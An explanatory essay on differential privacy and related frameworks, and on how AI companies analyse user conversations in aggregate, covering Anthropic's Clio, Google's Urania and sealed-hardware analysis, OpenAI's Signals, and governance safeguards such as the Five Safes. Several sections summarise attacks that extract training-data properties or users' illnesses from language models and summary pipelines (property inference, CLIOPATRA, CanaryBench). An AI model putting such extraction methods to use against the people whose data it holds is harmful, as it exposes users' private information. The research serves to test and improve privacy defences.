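The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from the Laplace distribution. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing a value y is (ε/2) · e^(−ε|y − c|). One person can change c by at most 1, so they can change the exponent by at most ε and the density by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1.

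Suppose a provider has 20,000 users in a town, and 6,000 of them have a memory about debt. On one street, 12 of 40 users do. The provider publishes noisy counts, which will fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

| | True count | Published at ε = 1 | Published at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town (20,000 users) | 6,000 | 5,997 to 6,003 | 5,970 to 6,030 |
| Street (40 users) | 12 | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |

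At ε = 1, the noise typically moves the town's 30% figure by 0.007 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, it moves the figure by 0.07 points, still far less than the 0.32-point sampling error for 20,000 randomly chosen users. Noise at ε = 0.1 makes the street's figure meaningless, but at ε = 1 that figure is still roughly right, so small areas are not automatically safe.

A provider would want to publish more than one table, and each one adds to the privacy loss. Ten tables about the same people at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1. A hundred have a combined ε of 10, which allows the odds of a result to change by a factor of 22,000. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, warns that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, and calls the choice of ε "a social question".

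The publisher must also limit how much each person can add to a figure, which Desfontaines calls contribution bounding. Otherwise, noise designed to hide one entry would not hide a person with fifty. Protection also depends on what counts as an entry. For example, *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that protects each conversation, so a user with many conversations has weaker protection overall.

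### The smoker's premium

Dwork explains the aim of differential privacy with a parable about Mary, a smoker who joins a study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premium, as it would have done even if she had never joined. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy guarantees that taking part in the study will make almost no difference to what happens to Mary, but the study's conclusions can still harm her.

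No useful database could keep the much stronger promise that the statistician Tore Dalenius once proposed, which was to reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Suppose a man knows that his neighbour owes exactly twice the town's average debt. Once anyone publishes the average, he can work out what she owes, whether or not her data went into it. Differential privacy's weaker promise also gives people a reason to take part in research, since joining adds little to their privacy risk.

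Researchers argued in public about this choice in 2021. Kenny and colleagues had used surnames, addresses and census data to guess the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their guesses were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the old 2010 data, so they concluded that the new method might not protect privacy universally. Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They argued that calling such guesses a breach would be "to define science to be a privacy attack", because the guesses come from a pattern in the population and would change if the voter moved across the country.

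Bun and colleagues are right that this exposes nobody's census answers, any more than guessing the race of a Lincoln County resident does. But that doesn't address harm to groups. If a lender charges an applicant more because she lives in an indebted district, she pays more even if her own data made no difference. She also couldn't have protected her neighbours by withholding her data, because differential privacy guarantees that one person's refusal changes the results very little.

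Noise of this kind would have done little to protect Japanese Americans in 1942. For a block with 80 Japanese American residents, the tables would usually have shown 77 to 83 at ε = 1, or 50 to 110 at ε = 0.1. The noise at ε = 0.1 would have hidden the fact that ten people had failed to report for removal, but the Army would still have known which blocks to search.

Differential privacy also restricts only what a procedure's output can reveal. Dwork points out that analysts working under it have to give up direct access to the raw data. If a provider publishes noisy tables but lets its own staff query the memories directly, it protects its users from outsiders but leaves them exposed to the provider.

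### Protecting several people at once

The definition gives some protection to several people together. Removing one person from the data changes the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε. Removing a second person multiplies that by another e^ε, so for k people the limit is e^(kε). Computer scientists call this property "group privacy", but it has nothing to do with a group's interest in what others learn about it. It limits how much a result can depend on the records of any k people, and the limit loosens very quickly. At ε = 0.1 it works out as follows:

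| People | Combined ε | Largest change in a result's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 4 (a family) | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 6,000 (everyone with a debt memory) | 600 | a number with 261 digits |

The provider could choose a smaller ε to compensate. To give 100 people a combined ε of 1, it would need noise with a standard deviation of about 141 people, or 0.7 points in the town's figure. That error is small, so the property can be useful for a family or the staff of a school. For all 6,000 people with debt memories, the standard deviation would be about 8,500 people, or 42 points, which is larger than the true figure of 30%.

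*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) also concludes that the guarantee is meaningful only when k is small compared with the size of the dataset. It adds that differential privacy was never meant to hide facts about populations.

Even one person's protection can be weaker than it looks when people resemble those around them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in *Pufferfish* that differential privacy keeps the change in an attacker's odds about a person within a factor of e^ε only if people's records are independent of one another. If an infection spreads so easily that either all ten members of a household have it or none do, the household changes the count of cases by ten, which is too much for noise of 1.4 people to hide. Someone who knew the number of cases in the area outside the household could then tell whether a particular member was infected. Defenders of differential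 privacy can reply, as with Mary, that removing the member's own record would not have prevented this.

### Choosing which facts to hide

Sometimes a fact about a whole population needs hiding. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) gives the example of Lebanon, which has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between its religions is so sensitive.

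Kifer and Machanavajjhala designed Pufferfish as a general way to specify such secrets. The publisher has to supply three lists:

- statements that might be harmful to reveal, such as "30% of the town's users are in debt"
- pairs of statements that a reader must not be able to tell apart, such as 30% and 40%
- the beliefs that possible attackers might hold about how the data arose, each written as a probability distribution

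For every pair of statements s and t, every possible result w and every listed belief θ under which both statements are possible, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(Data) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = w | t, θ]

and the same with s and t exchanged. An attacker who was sure that the debt rate was either 30% or 40%, and thought them equally likely, could then become at most 52.5% confident in one of them at ε = 0.1.

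The pairs allow fine distinctions. A hospital could hide whether Bob has cancer or AIDS but let readers learn that he is ill. A company could keep readers from estimating its total sales to within 20,000 units. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains that differential privacy and attribute privacy are both special cases of this framework.

This flexibility depends on the publisher's assumptions about attackers. With no assumptions, the procedure would have to make every possible dataset look alike, including one with no cancer patients and one with 10,000. Kifer and Machanavajjhala call the result "a total lack of utility". But if the publisher lists too few of the beliefs attackers might hold, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who knows something unexpected.

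Repeated releases are also harder to manage under Pufferfish. Under differential privacy the losses add up, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that Pufferfish guarantees combine only under certain conditions. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) takes up this problem and gives Pufferfish a privacy budget separate from the one for differential privacy.

Pufferfish leaves it to an expert in the subject to write the lists. For assistant memories, that would presumably be someone at the provider. An ad hoc group, such as people who are in debt and distrust the courts, would be protected only if that person had thought to list it.

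### What attribute privacy costs

Differential privacy protects the rows of a dataset that has one row per person and one column per characteristic. Zhang and colleagues wanted to protect a column, such as everyone's income or race. They distinguish a fact about the dataset from a fact about the population behind it. A hospital might want to hide how many of its own patients have a disease even though the national rate is public. For a provider, the fact about the dataset would be the debt rate among its users in a town, and the fact about the population would be the debt rate among the town's residents.

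Their main method, which protects facts about the dataset, adds noise according to how far the published figure would shift if the secret were different:

noise variance = (c × shift / ε)² − natural variance

The natural variance is how much the figure would vary by chance anyway. The constant c is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. If the formula gives a negative number, the figure needs no added noise.

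Suppose a provider wants to publish the share of a town's users who ask about overtime, but to hide whether 30% or 40% of them are in debt. The overtime figure would typically be 10% in the first case and 12% in the second. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the noise needs a standard deviation about 3.8 times that gap, or about 7.5 points, which is too much for a figure of 10% to be useful. If the two cases differed by only 0.05 points, chance variation among 20,000 users would hide the difference well enough for the provider to publish the exact figure. The method therefore preserves figures that have little to do with the secret, but makes those that would reveal it too noisy to use.

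Adding users does not help either. In a differentially private table, the noise matters less as the number of users grows. But here the shift from 10% to 12% is the same for 20,000 users as for 20 million, so the noise stays at about 7.5 points.

The provider must also know a lot about its data for the guarantee to hold. Zhang and colleagues assume that people's records are independent and that, for any given value of the secret, the published figure follows a bell curve. A version of the method allows other distributions but protects privacy less. To hide a fact about the underlying population, the provider must also know how that fact relates to every other characteristic in the data.

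Chen and Ohrimenko relaxed some of these requirements and tried the approach on records from the 1994 US census. For each group of 100 people, they published five statistics, including the average age and the number of women. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. They compared their methods with differential privacy set to protect all 100 people together. The errors below combine all five statistics, none of which could realistically exceed 100.

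| Method | Error at ε = 0.2 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for 100 people | 7,395 | 1,540 |
| Their basic method | 177 | 35 |
| Their most accurate variant | 70 | 13 |

Without noise, an attacker's statistical model could tell a share of 45% from one of 55% in 75% of cases. At ε = 0.1, its success rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance. But even the most accurate variant already had an error of 70 at ε = 0.2, and a smaller ε means more noise, so the settings that defeated the attack would have made the five statistics useless.

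Chen and Ohrimenko could also use thousands of other records in the same census file to estimate how the statistics depend on income. A provider might lack such records, and Chen and Ohrimenko concede that this step may be difficult in practice.

### What a trained model gives away

A company can also reveal facts about a population without publishing a table, by training a model on the data and letting people use it. Property inference is the attempt to recover such facts from a model.

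Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this with conversations between patients and doctors. They trained small open language models on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. To attack a model, they gave it openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and had it continue each one 2,000 times. GPT-4o labelled the sex of the imaginary patients, and the researchers used the share of women among them as their estimate for the training data.

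The estimates for Llama 3 were off by about 1 percentage point on average when the model had learned to reproduce whole conversations. The attack estimated the share of conversations about mental disorders, which was 5.1%, to within 0.6 points. It did worse on childbirth, with an error of 4.6 points on a true share of 10.6%. Asking the model directly for the percentage usually gave a poor answer.

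When Llama 3 was trained only to write the doctor's replies, estimates of the share of women were off by 6 to 24 percentage points. A more elaborate attack narrowed the error to 7 to 11 points. For that attack, the researchers trained dozens of their own models on data with known shares of women to learn how the share affects the frequency of certain words. The attack requires data similar to the company's and knowledge of how the company trained its model.

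These models each learned from one narrow collection. A commercial assistant trains on a vast mixture, so recovering the debt rate among its users in one town would probably be much harder. The risk is greater for a model trained specially on records from one hospital, region or customer group.

Differential privacy gives limited protection here, as one would expect from Mary's case. Members of the same team tested other defences in Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. The simplest is to discard training records until the sensitive share matches a harmless value. Discarding records cut a model's accuracy on a test of medical calculations from 37% to 35%. Adjusting the randomness of the model's output cut it to 31%.

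Their own defence leaves the training data alone and gives the finished model further training, which rewards it for producing a decoy share, such as equal numbers of men and women. It barely affected the quality of the model's medical answers. For a model trained on whole conversations, the average errors of the two attacks on the share of women were:

| Defence | Counting imaginary patients | Comparing word frequencies |
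|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Decoy training, first method | 17.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Decoy training, second method | 13.6 points | 8.2 points |
| For comparison: always guessing 50% | 13.0 points | 13.0 points |

The defence made the simple attack no better than guessing, but the word-frequency attack still extracted some information. Even after decoy training, the frequency of the word "her" closely followed the true share of women.

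Decoy training preserves more usefulness than attribute privacy does, but it offers no mathematical guarantee. The company has to decide in advance which fact to hide and what to put in its place, and a future attack might get around the decoy. Huang and colleagues also warn that a company could use the method to conceal things outsiders ought to know, such as a demographic bias in its training data.

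## How AI companies already analyse conversations in aggregate

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already analyse their users' conversations in bulk and publish some of the results, including figures for countries and US states. They use language models to read the conversations so that employees don't have to. The companies protect individual users in different ways, and outside researchers have found weaknesses in some of these protections.

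### Anthropic's Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out what people use Claude for. They ran it on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Suppose one of these came from a woman who described her father's dementia and asked how to find day care for him in their town. Clio would process it in five steps:

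1. A language model notes the conversation's language, topic and other attributes. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so it might record the topic as "finding day care for an older relative".
2. Another model turns the topic into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then groups nearby texts into clusters.
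3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A model audits the remaining summaries and removes those that still contain private information.

Thousands of clusters can remain after these steps, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy that lets an analyst move from a broad category, such as writing, to narrower ones. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that rate, a provider could process one conversation from each of 100 million users for about $49,000.

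Anthropic's definition of private information includes details that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. This goes further than most disclosure control, which protects only individuals and single firms. But it would not stop Clio from reporting a worry common in a large town or a large religion.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy on real conversations is probably lower, because they wander off topic more than invented ones. The researchers also tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. That is good evidence that Clio protects privacy in ordinary use, but the test did not include anyone trying to make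 it reveal private information.

The Clio paper also found that economic theory, ageing populations and anime were more common topics in other languages than in English, and that Japanese and Chinese conversations were especially likely to concern care for older people. This may not show what Japanese families worry about, because Clio's title for the cluster, "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care", could equally describe students writing essays.

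### Google's Urania

Clio's protection depends on language models following their instructions. Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to avoid this dependence by using differential privacy, which limits how much one conversation can change the odds of any result. Like Anthropic's Clio, Urania starts by grouping conversations with similar meanings. But its clustering algorithm adds noise and releases the centre of each cluster but not the list of conversations in it. Urania then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.

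For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a prepared list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A model then writes a summary from these keywords alone. The woman's conversation might contribute "dementia" and "care", but that model is never given her conversation, so it cannot repeat what she wrote. The clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts each have their own ε, and the total privacy loss is the sum of the three.

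Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that when they strengthened this protection by making ε smaller, Urania found fewer and less precise clusters, so its summaries covered fewer topics. Even so, language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to those of an unprotected system in up to 70% of comparisons. This may be because common keywords produce shorter and clearer summaries. A judge comparing two summaries also cannot tell that a whole topic is missing.

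Knop and Liu then tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The difference is small, and it provides little evidence about Clio itself because Anthropic has not published Clio's code and the Google team had to build a simplified imitation.

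### A study of image requests by country

In November 2026 Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study that applied Urania to Gemini. It covered 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people had asked Gemini to create or edit images. The researchers sorted these into about 800 clusters without looking at any image or individual prompt.

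The published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, so one conversation could raise the chance of a result from 10% to no more than 10.4%. Random sampling helps make such strong protection practical, because any one conversation was probably not in the sample. The limit is looser for frequent users. Someone with 100 conversations would have a combined ε of up to 4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 55.

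The study also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting, and reported the share of "yes" answers by country. Somalia ranked first for lighting, at 28.4%, just ahead of Malaysia and India. A country needed more than 100 "yes" answers to appear in the table, so Somalia may have had only about 350 conversations. The standard error would then be about 2.4 percentage points, and chance alone could have moved Somalia several places. Tucker-Ray and colleagues caution that differences between countries may also come from who uses Gemini in each one.

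The yes-or-no questions matter more than the clusters for population-level inference. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that Urania forms new clusters for each dataset, so an analyst cannot reliably use them to compare one topic across places or months. A fixed question avoids this problem. Google could replace the question about lighting with one about debt and tabulate the answers by town, and the mathematical guarantee for each conversation would still hold.

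Razeghi proposes a system that measures a fixed list of topics and caps how much each user can contribute to the totals, which protects whole users instead of single conversations. He tested it on consumer complaints and product reviews, so it is unclear how well it would work on assistant conversations.

### Analysis inside sealed hardware

Urania limits what its results can reveal, but it does not prevent a company from reading the conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a separate Google system that does more to restrict the company's own staff. It runs the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to look into.

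A user's phone encrypts the data and specifies which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the code, and outsiders can check that the sealed hardware is running it. Inside that hardware, Google's open model Gemma answers a question about each text, such as what its topic is. The software then counts the answers, adds noise and releases only the noisy totals.

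Google uses this system for Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones, and only for people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The published example has an ε of 1 per user, not per recording.

Analysts can change the question at any time. If they wrote one to single out a particular person, the noise added for differential privacy would hide the answer. But if they asked whether speakers sounded worried about money, they would get a nearly exact total, because the noise is small relative to the count for a large group.

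The protection also depends on the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current versions have known weaknesses. Tandon writes in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the system runs a small model on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 texts at a time. At that batch size, a provider would need 1,000 batches to process one text from each of 100 million users. Google hopes to move the work to faster chips.

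### Tests of the protections

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could get private information out of a system like Clio. They built their own copy and gave it invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. They recovered patients' illnesses from the summaries, and neither the auditing model nor a more capable one flagged any of the summaries that revealed an illness.

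The researchers consider runs on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe. The risk was much lower with 100,000 conversations, but a few still leaked. Small places are a particular problem, because a provider that ran such a system separately on each town might have only a few thousand conversations per town.

Urania leaked much less than the copy of Clio, even with an ε of 25. That setting lets the odds of a result change by a factor of up to 72 billion, so the mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless, but the noise still helped in practice. At an ε of 50, Urania also leaked a good deal. Google's image study used a far stricter setting, which is easier with millions of conversations because noise distorts large counts less.

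In a reply reported by Annamalai and colleagues, the Clio team commented on the attack's feasibility and acknowledged that attacks of this type pose a risk. The team was exploring better ways to filter sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

Desfontaines, in *Research highlight*, notes that the experiment did not use Anthropic's systems or any real user's data. He thinks Clio may not need differential privacy if Anthropic mostly keeps the results in-house and controls access well. But he objects to Anthropic presenting the design as private in itself without considering this kind of attack.

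Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested for a simpler failure by planting recognisable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations and checking whether they appeared in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted users directly, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Removing clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

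Clio and Urania are not designed to quote users, so the 50 leaks do not show how often they fail. Mehta's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because his software was built around the format of the planted strings. A phrase such as "the only midwife on the island" identifies someone without matching any format.

### What the companies have published about places

Anthropic publishes regional figures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The September 2025 edition drew on about one million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). Anthropic inferred users' locations from their IP addresses, then compared each place's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria. Within the US, Washington, DC, had the highest ratio at 3.82, followed by Utah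 at 3.78.

The reports also cover what people in each place do with Claude. Californians used it more than other Americans for IT, and Floridians used it more for financial services. Anthropic found that translation and language learning were about six times as common in Brazil as worldwide. These findings are mostly about work and study and would be hard to use against anyone.

According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, five states accounted for about half of all US use in November 2025, with only 38% of the working-age population. States with low use were catching up with the others, but countries with low use were not.

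The newest edition, Anthropic's June 2026 report, gives no figures for areas smaller than a country in its main text, but it is much more detailed about time, because Anthropic now samples conversations continuously and can follow them by the hour. Users ask for recipes most often around 6 p.m. and for advice on sleep around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. At weekends, people turn more to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A provider that can detect a tax deadline in its data could presumably also detect a bank failure or a strike, well before it showed up in an official survey.

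OpenAI publishes its figures on its Signals site, which it launched in February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by country, US state, age and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced detailed country figures in August. More than 10% of messages from Brazil and Colombia involved images or other media, compared with 7.8% worldwide. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

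According to OpenAI's data dictionary for the first version of Signals, the company made the tables by taking a random sample of 100,000 messages each month, having a model label them, and adding enough noise to give each message an ε of 2. For a service with a billion users, a sample of that size includes at most one user in 10,000, but OpenAI can still use it to describe how the whole user base behaves.

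Small areas are harder to measure accurately. If 15% of the messages came from the US, a full year's sample would include about 180,000 American messages, and only about 300 of those would be from Wyoming. If a topic made up 20% of Wyoming's messages, the estimate of its share would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points before OpenAI added any noise. OpenAI warns that its state figures are less precise for this reason. It could fix the problem by taking a larger sample, since it holds all the messages.

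| Release | Smallest area | Minimum count | What it leaves out or merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | US state | Thresholds for accounts and conversations, with no number on Clio's help page | Clusters that fail Clio's privacy audit |
| OpenAI's Signals | US state | "Sufficiently large populations", with no number given at launch | All but seven broad topics; rare work activities |
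| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | Country | 50 conversations per cluster; over 100 with a feature for a country to be ranked | Images made for purposes outside five categories |

OpenAI's seven topics include writing, technical help and practical guidance, but not religion, politics or debt. OpenAI (2026) excludes users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. If people who opt out are unusually worried about privacy, the figures will underrepresent users with such worries.

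The companies' findings sometimes differ. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania were catching up in messages per person, whereas Anthropic had found no sign of low-use countries catching up nine months earlier. Both could be right, because the dates and the users differ. Claude's users are unlike the general population. Of about 9,700 who answered a survey for Anthropic's June report, roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Each company's figures therefore describe only its own product's users, and neither company claims to have corrected them to represent whole countries.

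### What staff can see

Published tables contain only part of what a company knows. OpenAI's model sorted messages into 24 topics, which OpenAI merged into seven for publication. Advice on health, fitness and beauty was counted under "practical guidance", and messages about relationships were combined with greetings and games. OpenAI states that its researchers did not read the messages, but it says the noise protects the data it shares. Staff could therefore have more detailed and exact figures than the public.

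At Anthropic, staff access depends on the purpose of the analysis. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees cannot see raw conversations when they use Clio for research. They can explore thousands of clusters, of which Anthropic publishes only a selection. For safety work, Anthropic uses a different version that lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It used this version to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam. The same ability would let a company that finds a common worry in a population list the users who have it, although Anthropic has not reported using it for that.

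For its June survey, Anthropic also linked each person's answers about their job and expectations to as many as 20 of their Claude sessions. It used what it calls privacy-preserving methods and published only totals. The survey shows that a provider can count people instead of conversations and combine what they do with what they report about themselves, as a table of debt by town would require.

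Google's sealed hardware gives staff the least access, since it is designed to release only noisy totals. But Google has described using it only for features such as Recorder, not for conversations with Gemini. The image study, which analysed Gemini conversations, relied instead on Google's rules about who may look at the data and on Urania's limits on the results.

### Whether the companies pool stored memories

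All the analyses described here use conversations or recordings, and none of the companies lists stored memories among the inputs:

- Anthropic describes Clio's input as conversations from Claude.ai. For the June 2026 report it sampled conversations, coding sessions and requests from software developers, and added survey answers.
- OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* states that its model reads one message together with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. It removes identifying details and separates the text from the user's account first.
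- Google's Urania takes a set of conversations, and its sealed system has processed transcripts from Recorder.

No public document appears to show that any of the three companies pools memories to study a population, but none of them appears to have promised not to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy policies allow them to aggregate personal data for research, and neither policy clearly treats memories differently from other personal data.

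Some information from memories probably enters the analysis anyway. If Claude remembers that a user is paying off a car loan and mentions it in a reply, that detail becomes part of the conversation, and Clio may include it in its analysis.

The companies would not need new technology to analyse memories directly. Liu and colleagues note that Urania's techniques could work on any collection of texts. An outsider would struggle to detect a switch from messages to memories, because a table of topics by state would look the same either way.

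## Safeguards against harmful inference about groups

Statisticians developed disclosure control, such as rounding figures before publication, for organizations like census offices, where the danger comes from people who read the published tables. A census office keeps the exact figures but can do little with them, since it doesn't lend money or sell advertising, and US law limits it to statistical work. An AI provider, by contrast, can act on what it learns. A provider that publishes nothing complies with every rule about small counts and noise, but it could still use a table of the exact level of distrust in each town to change what its assistant tells people there.

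Limits on publication protect people only from outsiders. Guarding against misuse by the provider itself requires controls on which questions its staff may ask of the data and what the company may do with the answers.

### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies have some experience with the second kind of limit, because they let certain researchers work with confidential records. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed a framework called the Five Safes in 2003 to describe how it does this. Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, sets out its five questions:

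- Projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- People: can the researchers be trusted to use it properly?
- Settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
- Data: could the records themselves reveal something about a person?
- Outputs: could the results?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and strong control in one area can make up for weak control in another. An agency can't check who downloads a public file, so the data in it must be very safe. In a data enclave, which is a secure room or server, vetted researchers see detailed records, and the agency checks their results before releasing them. Some agencies also run validation servers, where researchers write their analysis using artificial records that resemble the real ones, and the agency then runs it on the real data.

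*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) points out that differential privacy covers only two parts of this framework, the data and the outputs. It doesn't limit who asks a question or why. The paper also describes two flows of information, one from the data to researchers and one from the results to the public. A provider has a third, from its data to its own business decisions. The analyst, the person who approves the analysis and the manager who uses the result may all work for the same company. In that case, the company would both ask and answer the framework's five questions.

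| Safeguard | Question it answers | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Not storing sensitive memories, or keeping them on the user's device | Data | Everyone, including the provider |
| Sealed computation | Settings | The provider's staff |
| Minimum area and group sizes | Outputs | People who see the results |
| Ban on listed traits by small area | Outputs | People who see the results, and the provider if the ban covers internal tables |
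| Separate teams | People, settings | The provider's other departments |
| Review board | Projects | The provider and its customers |
| Representatives of affected groups | Projects | The provider and its customers |
| Public register of queries | None | Nobody directly |
| Outside audit | None | Nobody directly |

The company still has to answer the five questions itself, but a register and an audit let outsiders check whether its answers are true. This check matters more for a company with a product to sell than for a statistics office.

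### Holding less data

The most complete protection is not to hold the notes at all. If a provider keeps politics out of its assistant's memory, as Anthropic does by default, no manager, hacker or court can take a political note from that memory. A provider could also store memories on the user's phone, which would send only the notes relevant to each question. The provider would see a note about debt when the user asked about a loan, but it would have no collection to search as long as it did not keep a copy.

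These choices also determine what data governments can get. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the campaign group CDT said there that what a company can disclose depends on whether it keeps the data and can link it to a user.

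These safeguards have drawbacks, mostly for users. An assistant that can't remember a user's religion may keep suggesting lunch meetings during Ramadan, and memories stored only on a phone are lost with the phone unless the user has a backup. Providers also use retained data to improve accuracy and safety, which may be harder if they keep less of it.

The protection also has gaps. Chats often contain the same facts as the notes, so a provider that drops the notes but keeps the chats has mainly made those facts harder to count. The provider can also guess the missing facts from other notes.

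European data protection authorities could enforce limits on storage, because the GDPR requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. Outsiders can check some of what a provider stores, as Jarin and colleagues did by comparing memory pages with the assistants' answers. Their test would miss a note that the provider kept but never let the assistant use.

### Restricting the questions

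Sealed computation, which Google uses for its Recorder app, still lets employees ask almost anything about a group. A user's phone already specifies which processing steps may open its data, and a stricter design could include the exact wording of the question in those steps. A new question about voting would then need fresh approval, for example from a review board whose digital signature the phone required. This would slow down product research. Google logs the analysis software publicly, as Lagzdin and Ramage explain, so outsiders could verify the rule, although few people have the skill.

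Minimum sizes are much easier to apply. A provider could refuse to produce any figure about fewer than, say, 100 users, which would protect individuals but do little for groups. The first table of Arab Americans that customs officials received included only cities and groups above a minimum size, and it still alarmed the people it described.

Setting a minimum size for reported areas gives groups more protection. In the earlier example of a city of one million, officers could use a neighbourhood table to find four neighbourhoods of 5,000 where one resident in four worries about immigration papers. Suppose the provider reported only districts of 100,000, and each of the four neighbourhoods lay in a different district. Those four districts would then show a rate of about 1.7%, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, and officers searching them would find one such person for every 58 residents. But larger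 areas also hide local problems from anyone trying to help. A regulator could easily check whether published tables meet the minimum, but would need access to the company's systems to check internal ones.

A ban on listed traits would forbid any small-area table of politics, religion, ethnicity or immigration status, no matter who asked for it. EU law already contains a similar ban for political advertising. An auditor can apply such a ban without guessing anyone's intentions. But other facts can stand in for the listed traits. A table of users who ask when to break a fast during Ramadan is close to a table of Muslims. The list would probably also leave out ad hoc groups.

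### Restricting the use

Some harms begin only when a company acts on what it knows. To prevent these, a provider could let a statistical team study its users but bar it from passing results to the advertising, product or political departments. The team would need its own staff, access rights and reporting line. This would apply a rule like the statistics-only rule in the 1929 census law to a private company.

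Keeping the statistical and product teams separate is difficult at a company whose product depends on understanding users. If the statistical team learns that people in one region struggle with tax forms, most users would want the product team to know. But if it learns that those people distrust the press, a product manager might change which news sources the assistant uses and call that an improvement too. Both teams also report to the same chief executive. An auditor could check records of who opened which table, but not what colleagues told each other in conversation.

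A review board would decide whether staff should study a sensitive question. Staff would tell the board which trait and area they wanted to study, who would receive the results and what the recipients planned to do with them. The board could refuse, or approve the project with larger areas or fewer recipients.

Health research offers a model. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes a platform for analysing English patient records, where a project must be lawful and, if it uses health service data, in the public interest. UK law also provides for accrediting researchers and their projects. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, argue that the framework's question about the project differs in kind from the other four, because it concerns whether the work is worth doing, while the others concern how to carry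 it out.

One test is whether the expected benefit to society outweighs the possible loss of privacy for the individual. A board that applied this test literally could approve a map of distrust by postcode, because each person would lose almost no privacy. The board would have to ask separately whether the results could harm the people they describe.

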